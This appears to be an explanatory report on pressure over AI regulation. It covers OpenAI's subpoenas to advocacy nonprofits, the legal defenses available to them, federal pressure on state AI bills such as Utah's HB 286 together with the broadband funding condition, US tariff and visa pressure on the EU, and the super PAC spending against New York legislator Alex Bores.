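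The judge's ruling concerned when OpenAI could pursue questions about Meta and the bid. It partly overlapped with the subpoenas to nonprofits, because OpenAI had asked Encode about both subjects, but the judge did not decide whether an advocacy group must give a company its correspondence about a bill. Critics who have cited the judge's remark as a rebuke for those subpoenas therefore go too far. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute on October 2, more than a month after the ruling.

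In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. His lawyer promised to appeal.

### Testing the charge of intimidation

The subpoenas were partly relevant to the lawsuit. OpenAI had accused Musk of running a campaign against it, in counterclaims that a judge had allowed to proceed. If he had secretly paid nonprofits to join in, that would have been evidence for those claims. Still, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant, especially when the links looked speculative. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend. The bill, which dealt with safety frameworks and incident reports, mattered to the case only if Musk was behind it, and OpenAI could have limited its request to whether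 he was.

The breadth of the requests is the best-supported part of the charge, since Kwon published the text himself. He is right that lawyers often start with "all documents", but OpenAI's lawyers limited the request about donations to money from Musk and his companies. They evidently knew how to write a narrow request and chose not to for SB 53, OpenAI's governance and Encode's other donors.

The timing of OpenAI's subpoenas is weaker evidence of a plan to distract its critics than those critics think. OpenAI served Encode a few weeks before the final votes on SB 53, and served Johnston while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. A company would want its critics distracted at those times, but discovery in the Musk case was also under way, and OpenAI did not choose the legislature's calendar. The request to LASST about SB 1047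 fits poorly with a plan to obstruct SB 53, because SB 1047 had failed almost a year earlier. It fits better with curiosity about how these groups lobby, though that motive would not reflect well on OpenAI either.

The subpoenas burdened some recipients more than others. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved his three-person organization thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston says that every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. No insurer has publicly confirmed his account, but this kind of harm is plausible and would outlast the subpoena, even if OpenAI did not intend it.

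OpenAI also had less burdensome ways to find out about Musk. It could put the same questions to Musk, who as a party to the case had to answer relevant ones. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with him. A company need not take a critic's word for this, and a subpoena can turn up documents that contradict it. But a subpoena limited to funding from Musk and communications with him would have been enough to check, and Calvin and Johnston have both indicated that they would have had little objection to one. Grimmelmann added that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

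None of this shows what OpenAI was trying to achieve, but one later piece of evidence supports its explanation. In April 2026 an OpenAI lawyer wrote to WME, a Hollywood talent agency that had begun sending out press releases for Musk's lawyer, to ask about its work for Musk and any work for Meta. Jones (2026), who saw the letter, reported this in *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama*. A talent agency has no obvious role in AI legislation, so OpenAI seems to have believed, or at least kept pursuing, its theory that Musk was coordinating attacks. That could explain the questions about Musk, but not why the company needed Encode's emails about SB 53.

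A demand from a company worth half a trillion dollars for a three-person nonprofit's private correspondence would probably frighten a reasonable person, so it can be called intimidating whatever the motive. The stronger accusation, that OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to frighten supporters of a bill, is possible but unproved.

### How the recipient of a subpoena can resist

Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who issues a subpoena in a federal lawsuit must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing "undue burden or expense" on the recipient, and a judge must penalize a lawyer who doesn't. This weakens Kwon's point about negotiation, because the duty applies when the lawyer sends the subpoena, not only after the recipient complains.

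A recipient should make any objection in writing within 14 days, or by the deadline for producing the documents if that comes first. She can then withhold whatever the objection covers unless the other side gets a judge to order her to produce it. Any such order must protect anyone who isn't a party to the case from significant expense. She can also go to court first and ask the judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena. The judge must quash or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material. Ignoring a subpoena is the worst choice, since a judge can hold the recipient in contempt.

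Encode took the inexpensive option of sending an objection. OpenAI apparently did not go to court, and Encode did not hand over the emails. The rule protected Encode, but it is most useful to people who know about it. Johnston learned that he didn't need to produce everything only after he found a lawyer, and he has said that someone a bit less experienced might have given in.

Advocacy groups can also rely on the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state had demanded the names of the civil rights organization's members in Alabama, and a state court had fined the NAACP $100,000 for refusing. The Supreme Court sided with the NAACP. Members whose names had come out had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and the justices reasoned that such reprisals would deter people from joining. Forced disclosure can therefore violate the freedom of association even when the state doesn't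 ban the group or punish membership.

*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is closer to Encode's situation, because private litigants wanted the documents. Couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, had asked for the internal messages of the campaign behind it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied a test with two steps:

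1. The group must show that disclosure would probably discourage people from associating with it, for example because members would leave or because organizers would stop speaking candidly to one another.
2. The side seeking the documents must then show that they are highly relevant to its case, that the request is carefully tailored, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere.

A court refused to make a campaign against same-sex marriage hand over its private discussions of strategy, but the protection does not depend on a group's politics.

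OpenAI would have had trouble at the second step. Its SB 53 request was hardly tailored, and it asked for a complete list of Encode's donors when it was looking for one man. But the Ninth Circuit limited its holding to private messages within the core group that planned the campaign. An internal Encode memo about SB 53 would be covered. An email to a senator's office probably would not, and those emails were among the things Calvin most objected to handing over. Encode could still have argued that they were irrelevant or that the request was too burdensome. Johnston's position was less certain, because federal judges in Oklahoma do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

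Subpoenas from government investigators are a separate problem because they often don't require a lawsuit. New Jersey's attorney general demanded donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that runs pregnancy centers opposed to abortion, while investigating whether it had misled people. First Choice sued in federal court. The state argued that the group had not yet been injured because the subpoena had no force until a state court ordered compliance. First Choice answered that the demand itself would scare donors away. The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025. It concerned when a group can get into federal court, which matters to a small nonprofit because donors may stop giving before a final ruling.

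In October 2026 a federal judge in West Virginia blocked enforcement of two outstanding state subpoenas for 14 days, according to Reason, which published long extracts from the decision. Attorney General McCuskey had demanded ten years of files from the environmental groups West Virginia Rivers Coalition and 350.org, in part because they had relied on a climate scenario that researchers have since retired. He had already withdrawn his demand for the names of their funders, but he still wanted their drafts, internal arguments, the coalitions they had joined and their comments to government agencies. Judge Joseph Goodwin found that the groups would probably succeed on their freedom-of-association claim. He noted that the attorney general had publicly condemned the groups' advocacy and could not identify any consumer they had cheated.

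These demands resemble the ones Encode received, and a lawyer for an AI safety group would certainly cite the ruling. But its value as a precedent is limited, because it is a temporary order from a single trial judge and Goodwin's reasoning rests on a state official using public power against critics. OpenAI is a private company defending itself in a case that Musk started. *Perry* shows that the First Amendment still applies in private lawsuits, because a court would have to order the disclosure, but a private litigant usually has a better reason for wanting evidence than an official with no lawsuit under way.

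### Why anti-SLAPP laws often miss subpoenas

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is brought mainly to burden or silence someone for taking part in public debate. The plaintiff may not care about winning, because the defendant suffers from the expense and worry long before any verdict. Most American states have anti-SLAPP statutes that let a defendant end such a case early.

Under California's anti-SLAPP law, the defendant first shows that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, or the judge strikes the claim. Discovery normally stops while the judge decides, and a defendant who wins can recover legal fees. X, Musk's social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case in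 March 2024, partly under the California law.

Encode and Midas could not file an anti-SLAPP motion, because it can only be used to strike a legal claim and OpenAI never sued them. The District of Columbia's law also has a special motion to quash, which lets people challenge subpoenas for their identifying information in certain cases about advocacy, but it would not cover most of what OpenAI asked for. Congress has never passed a federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal judges disagree about how much of the state laws to apply. A legislature could partly fix this by making anyone who serves an overbroad subpoena on an advocacy group pay the group's legal fees. Rule 45 already allows something similar, but the group has to persuade a judge that the lawyer failed in the duty to avoid imposing an undue burden.

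The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave member states until May 7, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element. A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and a claimant who brings abusive proceedings can face penalties and an order to pay the defendant's costs. Someone who lives in the EU can also ask a court at home for compensation if a claimant based outside the EU brings an abusive case against her abroad. A Belgian court could therefore order an AI company based outside the EU to compensate a Brussels campaigner for an abusive lawsuit in California over her advocacy. She would have a much weaker argument if the company only subpoenaed her as a witness in somebody else's lawsuit, because the directive, like the American statutes, mainly protects people who have been sued.

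## Government pressure on lawmakers

Federal officials have more ways to press a state legislator than companies do. They can sue her state, withhold its grants, or tell her party's leaders that the president wants her bill dropped. The Trump administration has done some of each over state AI laws, and it has used tariffs and visas in a parallel dispute with the European Union. It did most of this openly, so people mainly disagree about whether the pressure was legitimate and how much effect it had.

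### The Utah memo

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a one-sentence memo dated February 12 from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with the states. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, Doug Fiefia's proposal for safety and child-protection plans, and called it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda". The memo does not cite a law, object to a particular clause or threaten a penalty.

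Until then the bill had met little open resistance. On January 27 a House committee recommended it by eight votes to none, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). But the House had already stopped work on the bill when the memo arrived, so the memo can't have caused the hold. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that members "circled" it, Utah's term for setting a bill aside, on February 5. UPR wrongly reports that the hold came a few days after the memo.

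Private pressure might have caused the hold on the bill. Axios' *Scoop* quotes an unnamed source who said White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill, had offered no changes that would make it acceptable, and had told him nothing he did would make them happy. If so, the first conversations took place around the start of February, close to the date of the hold. Fiefia later confirmed that he had been hearing the administration's concerns before the memo came. Nobody has shown that House leaders set the bill aside because of this pressure.

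The memo probably did more to keep the bill from coming back. It went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, so House members had reason to think the bill would fail there even if they passed it. "The bill is unfortunately dead," Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in early March. She blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. McKay supported the bill, so she isn't a neutral witness, but House Speaker Mike Schultz also said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

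Fiefia's account changed. In February he told KUER, a Utah public radio station, that he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership". After the session ended, he blamed the administration's intervention for the lack of a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*. He may have been tactful in February because the bill still had a chance. He was not deterred from pursuing the issue. Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that he was running for the state Senate in April on a pledge to tackle AI.

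The administration never explained in public what made the bill unfixable. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security but did not elaborate when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). An unnamed White House official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not address the memo. The administration argued more generally that companies need one national set of rules. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said only Congress could give innovators certainty about how to develop their products.

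That argument doesn't fit HB 286 well. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary hostile to the White House, points out that the bill copied much of California's SB 53, including its revenue threshold and incident-reporting deadlines, and provided for harmonization with federal reporting rules. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had praised New York's governor for moving her state's law closer to California's. The administration's position can still be read as consistent. Sacks had criticized SB 53 itself, and each state that copied it made it more of a national standard that Congress hadn't chosen. If the White House wanted no state rules for frontier developers, it would oppose HB 286 however closely the bill followed SB 53.

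Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, objected within about a week. He told a conference in Washington that regulation "should be left to the states", and that he would get involved once companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state".

On March 3, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states, including 13 from Ohio and two from Utah, asked Trump to stop trying to block state AI laws. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they praise his AI policy at length before complaining of officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states". MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, organized the letter. It is therefore a lobbying document, though the legislators signed it under their own names. The letter is good evidence that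 some Republicans objected, but it doesn't reliably show how many did.

The letter also concerned Florida. According to Model Republic, White House officials had contacted legislators there about opposing an "AI Bill of Rights" backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican. The state Senate passed the bill anyway, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. The White House appears to have succeeded, though Perez had been feuding with DeSantis over other issues since early 2025 and may not have needed much persuading.

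None of this was unlawful on the known facts. A president's staff may tell state legislators what they think of a bill, as a company or a union may. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, that Congress cannot order a state legislature not to pass a law. A White House office can't either, but the memo gave no order. If it frightened anyone, that was probably because of what the administration had already said it would do to states with AI laws it disliked.

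### What the December order does

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gives the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with listed laws must be denied certain leftover broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies must consider whether they can attach a similar condition to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving them.

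The order's exemption for child safety is much narrower than news reports have often suggested. Under Section 8, the president's advisers are to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, but the draft must not propose preempting lawful state protections for children. The exemption does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, the Commerce Department from listing one, or White House staff from lobbying against one. The Utah memo was therefore consistent with the order, even if it was in tension with Sacks's public assurance that "kid safety, we're going to protect".

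The Justice Department created the task force on January 9, 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, its members come from several senior department offices, and it consults Sacks about which laws to challenge. In April, the department made its first constitutional challenge in an AI case by joining a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The Colorado law required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and medical care to guard against discrimination. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended discriminatory effects while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

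Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one weeks before the original was due to take effect on June 30. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had signed the original reluctantly in 2024 and had worried ever since about driving technology companies away. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on state laws that make companies alter truthful AI output. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the proposal suggests that federal law may preempt even the narrower version.

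In August the Justice Department also filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The Colorado and Minnesota laws do not address catastrophic risk. In March, Axios had named California's and New York's frontier AI laws as the most likely first targets.

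### The broadband money

The funding condition concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion to connect homes and businesses that lacked good internet service. After the administration pushed states toward cheaper technology, about $21 billion was left over. States had expected to spend their share on things such as training and getting more people online.

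The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, missed a March 2026 deadline to announce which states would lose this money. Its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that there was a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but "no final decision" on the condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September NTIA set aside part of the money for a new round of bidding to connect places that earlier rounds had missed. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, including two Republicans, were still asking for guidance on the rest at the end of that month. In late November Nebraska still did not know whether it would receive its leftover share.

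The agency had held up money for every state, including those with no AI law to object to, and had not formally disqualified any of them. The threat still led Louisiana legislators to shelve bills and made members of the Missouri Senate hesitate over a bill by Joe Nicola, a Republican, that would have made a person or company liable for any harm an AI system caused. "It will literally cost us $900 million," said Louis Riggs, a Republican in the Missouri House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Nicola said he would ask the White House for its views, hoping to ease the opposition.

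Riggs was predicting something that NTIA had not said. Its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, had told an industry conference in March that the condition would apply to only "a handful of states", with laws that directly affected "the development and success of AI". That describes California's SB 53 fairly well, but not obviously a Louisiana bill on health insurance decisions. Legislators who could not tell which laws the condition covered were more cautious than the administration had publicly asked them to be. There is no sign that the administration delayed the guidance to encourage this caution. Roth said her agency was being careful to make sure the money produced measurable results.

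### When a funding condition becomes coercion

Congress often uses money to get states to do what it could not order them to do. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold 5 percent of certain highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, sued and lost. The Supreme Court said that such a condition must:

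1. serve the general welfare;
2. be stated unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to;
3. relate to the federal purpose of the money;
4. not require the state to do something unconstitutional.

The Court added that an offer could be so coercive that pressure turned into compulsion, but it considered putting 5 percent of highway funds at stake only "relatively mild encouragement".

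For 25 years the Court never found that a condition went too far, until *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a case on the Affordable Care Act. Congress had told states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults or risk losing all their federal Medicaid money, including what they received for existing patients. That could have cost a typical state more than a tenth of its budget. Seven justices found the threat unconstitutional, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". He also objected that Congress was using money for an established program to make states join what he saw as a new one.

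The amount of money tied to the broadband condition is much closer to the amount in *Dole* than to the Medicaid money. Missouri's $900 million is a one-time sum equal to about 2 percent of one year's state budget. The money at stake in *Dole* was less than half of 1 percent of South Dakota's budget, while the Medicaid money was many times larger and came every year. A state would probably lose if it sued only on the ground that it had no real choice.

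A legal challenge to the condition would be stronger on the ground that its terms are unclear. The 2021 broadband law does not mention AI regulation, and states had already planned their networks under it when the president added the condition. The word "onerous" is also too vague for anyone to comply with. California made a similar complaint in November 2026 about other conditions on $1.4 billion of its broadband grant. It accepted the money but wrote that the terms were vague and did not override state law, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

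It is more debatable whether the condition meets the requirement that it relate to the money's purpose. The order tells NTIA to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI services that depend on fast networks. In *Dole* the Court accepted that a drinking age was related to safe highways, and that loose connection gives the administration some hope. But it is hard to see how an annual audit of OpenAI would affect whether a home in rural southern Illinois gets broadband.

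A more basic problem is that Congress did not impose this condition. *Dole* and *NFIB* are about how far Congress may go, and a president normally has no power to attach conditions to money that Congress has appropriated. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled on that ground against an earlier Trump order, which had threatened to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. House Democrats made the same argument about the broadband money in March 2026, calling any such restriction "blatantly unlawful", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). The administration would presumably answer that the broadband statute lets NTIA decide which uses of leftover money to approve, and the order cites that part of the statute. NTIA may deny money for a use that doesn't serve the program, but it seems unlikely that it may also do so because of an unrelated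 state law.

A court may not rule on the condition for some time. Until NTIA names the states it considers ineligible, a state would struggle to show that the condition has harmed it, and a judge might well dismiss its lawsuit as premature. Legislators have to decide whether to file bills before a court rules.

### Tariffs, visas and Europe's digital rules

The United States has also pressed the European Union to change its technology laws. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that promised to defend American companies from "overseas extortion", meaning digital taxes, fines and regulations, and proposed tariffs in response. That August he threatened countries that kept such rules with substantial new tariffs and limits on chip exports.

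Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the trade more explicit in Brussels on November 24, 2025. He said that if the EU adopted a more balanced approach to its digital rules, Washington would also settle the dispute over its 50 percent tariffs on European steel and aluminum. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, told Politico that this was "blackmail" and that Europe would not accept it.

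Ribera was using the word "blackmail" loosely, and EU law has a better term, "economic coercion". The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, defines this as applying or threatening trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Lutnick's offer fits that definition reasonably well. The Commission did not invoke the instrument, perhaps because European exporters had much to lose from a trade war.

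The American complaint is that the rules target American companies. This complaint is strongest against the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. By late 2025 the European Commission had applied it to seven companies. Five were American, one was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the last was Booking, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. The Commission replies that the law selects companies by size and number of users, not nationality, and that Europe has few companies that large. Both points are true, but the legislators who chose the thresholds would have known which companies would meet them. The complaint is weaker against the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and transparency. Its strictest rules also apply to Zalando, a German clothing retailer, and to Chinese shopping sites.

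American officials object to the Digital Services Act mainly because they consider it censorship. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and keeping data from researchers. None of those findings was about removing posts. The US trade representative then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral.

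On December 23 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for nonprofits that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation. They included Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organizing efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. Ahmed, who lives legally in the United States, went to court, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

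These visa bans are closer to intimidation than the tariff offers are, because they punish particular people for writing a law or campaigning for one, whereas a tariff affects a whole economy. Others in the same line of work will notice. The State Department responds that no foreigner has a right to enter the country and that these five had interfered with Americans' free speech.

Very little of this concerned the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Breton had also worked on that law, but the American case against him was about social media. The US government objected to the AI Act separately. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that Washington had written to the Commission opposing a code of practice on how developers of the most capable models can comply with the Act. The Commission published the code that July anyway, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

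On November 19, 2025, five days before Lutnick's visit, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, which were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

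American pressure may have contributed to the postponement, but Europeans had strong reasons of their own. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the law were late, and in July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The postponement also did not affect the duties on developers of the most capable models, which had applied since August 2025. These duties, which include assessing and reducing severe risks, are the part of the law that most resembles an American AI safety bill.

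## Election spending as a warning to legislators

Companies and investors can spend heavily to defeat a legislator whose bill they dislike. Critics say Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light AI regulation, did this to Alex Bores to frighten other legislators. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 after the network spent more than $8 million against him. It is much less clear whether the spending caused his defeat or frightened anyone.

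### How one defeat can influence other legislators

Congress has 535 voting members, and even a rich super PAC can afford to fight only a few of them. It can still influence the rest if they see what happens to one colleague and conclude they could be next. For this to work, legislators have to know why the super PAC chose its target, believe it would do so again, and think the spending did real damage. Voters don't need to know any of this, so the ads can attack the target on whatever issue hurts most. Unspent money can also deter legislators, because one who is thinking of sponsoring a bill can look up the group's balance in its election filings.

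The crypto industry used this method in 2024, mainly through a super PAC called Fairshake. That March, crypto companies and investors put $10 million into defeating Katie Porter, a Democrat running in California's Senate primary, and claimed some of the credit when she lost. Kristin Smith, who ran an industry trade group, warned that teaming up with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of crypto, "is going to make your election much more difficult", according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024). Some of the industry's ads that season never mentioned crypto, appealing instead to Democrats on abortion rights and gun safety and to Republicans on taxes and inflation. Representative Brad Sherman, a crypto skeptic, thought the money's effect on elections was probably overstated, but said the "shot across the bow" of members whose races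 the industry had stayed out of might matter more.

Fairshake then spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. He lost. Ohio is a strongly Republican state, so he might have lost anyway, but a senator with similar views could not be sure of that. (Brown won in November 2026, partly by campaigning on unease about data centers, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.)

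Chris Lehane, a political consultant who worked in Bill Clinton's White House, helped set up Fairshake. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and now runs its global affairs. In *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky cites an unnamed operative whose summary of how the crypto lobby treated even mild critics included the phrase "we'll end your career". Lehane has described his own approach more mildly, saying in a talk at Amherst College that people who attack you should pay "some type of price", at least by having their backers and motives exposed.

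Leading the Future launched in August 2025, modeled on Fairshake and advised by Lehane. Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman, runs it with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded both networks, as the newsletter writer Molly White points out. Lehane says he is no longer involved, and OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the network. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that in May 2026 the head of Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny this. There is good evidence that Lehane helped design the network, but none that OpenAI ordered the campaign against Bores.

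### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future picked Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was one of many candidates in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Its first ad, in December, criticized him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

In January the network shifted its attacks from AI policy to Bores's past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Think Big, the network's arm for Democratic races, ran an ad accusing him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". In one of the most Democratic districts in the country, this accusation was likely to do more damage than criticism of his AI policy. Think Big reported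 spending $326,000 on the new ad, compared with almost $120,000 on the first, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

Bores's campaign sent Think Big and the television stations a letter demanding that they stop running the ads, calling the claims "false and defamatory". Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract, and his campaign says he refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he did work on. In his reply, Vlasto offered no evidence to the contrary, but accused Bores of hypocrisy and told him to disclose everything he had done at Palantir. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* quotes five current and former Palantir employees who considered the ads opportunistic. Some of them also thought the ads misrepresented his record.

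There is therefore no public evidence that Bores built or sold technology for ICE. His own account of leaving Palantir also has problems. He worked there from November 2014 to March 2019 and became one of the few people leading its federal work. In 2022 he said he quit "when they made the decision to renew" the ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. But ICE renewed it five months after he left, and critics had been objecting in public for two years before that, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). His spokesperson said he had expected the renewal. An ad asking why he stayed so long would have been fair, but awkward for Leading the Future to run, since one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto responded that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm.

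News stories about the race often cite a single total for AI money, which hides the fact that most of it supported Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives these figures for the main outside spenders:

| Spender | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | More than $8 million | Against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | More than $13 million | For Bores |
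| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | $2.5 million | For Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg | The former mayor himself | At least $10 million | For Micah Lasher, the winner |

Groups that favor AI safety rules spent more than twice as much to support Bores as Leading the Future spent to oppose him. Miller and colleagues wrote that Big Tech's money "buried" him, which seems inconsistent with those figures.

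Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35, a margin of just over 4,000 votes according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. Lasher had always been the favorite. He was a protégé of the retiring representative, Jerrold Nadler, and Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed him. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. The attention may have helped Bores. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) judged within weeks that becoming the industry's first enemy had lifted his campaign.

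The money spent to support him also exposed him to criticism. Leading the Future called him the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for, and a rival, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Both sides advertised so heavily that nobody can say how many votes the Palantir ads moved, though a shift of 4,000 is possible.

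Bores thought Leading the Future was aiming at other legislators. He told Lapowsky that it had announced its plans so early "to try to scare anyone else from taking action". Lasher had also backed the RAISE Act, and Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, said before the vote that his side would "win either way". If Leading the Future only wanted a friendlier representative from Manhattan, $8 million bought it very little, which supports Bores's view. But the network may have just wanted to keep Bores himself out of Congress, since he is a former engineer who wrote the law and would probably have been a more effective advocate there than Lasher.

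Bores also thought the campaign had backfired. He told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Larsen said he had entered the race because of what he called "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates", so the apparent warning brought at least one wealthy opponent into politics. By June, Leading the Future had endorsed the amended RAISE Act, so legislators might reasonably be unsure what lesson to draw from Bores's defeat.

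### Spending and results across the 2026 elections

The Bores race dominated AI spending in 2026. Sledge's analysis of federal filings for The Intercept found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis.

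Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger at AI and data centers. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future says money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a little-known candidate familiar and shape his approach to AI. Both explanations are plausible. A network that wanted to scare sitting members of Congress would also prefer primaries, since many members hold seats that the other party can't win.

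Most voters who saw the ads would not have known that the ads had anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study for the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams, a Utah candidate, for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran ads that sounded supportive or critical of Trump depending on the audience.

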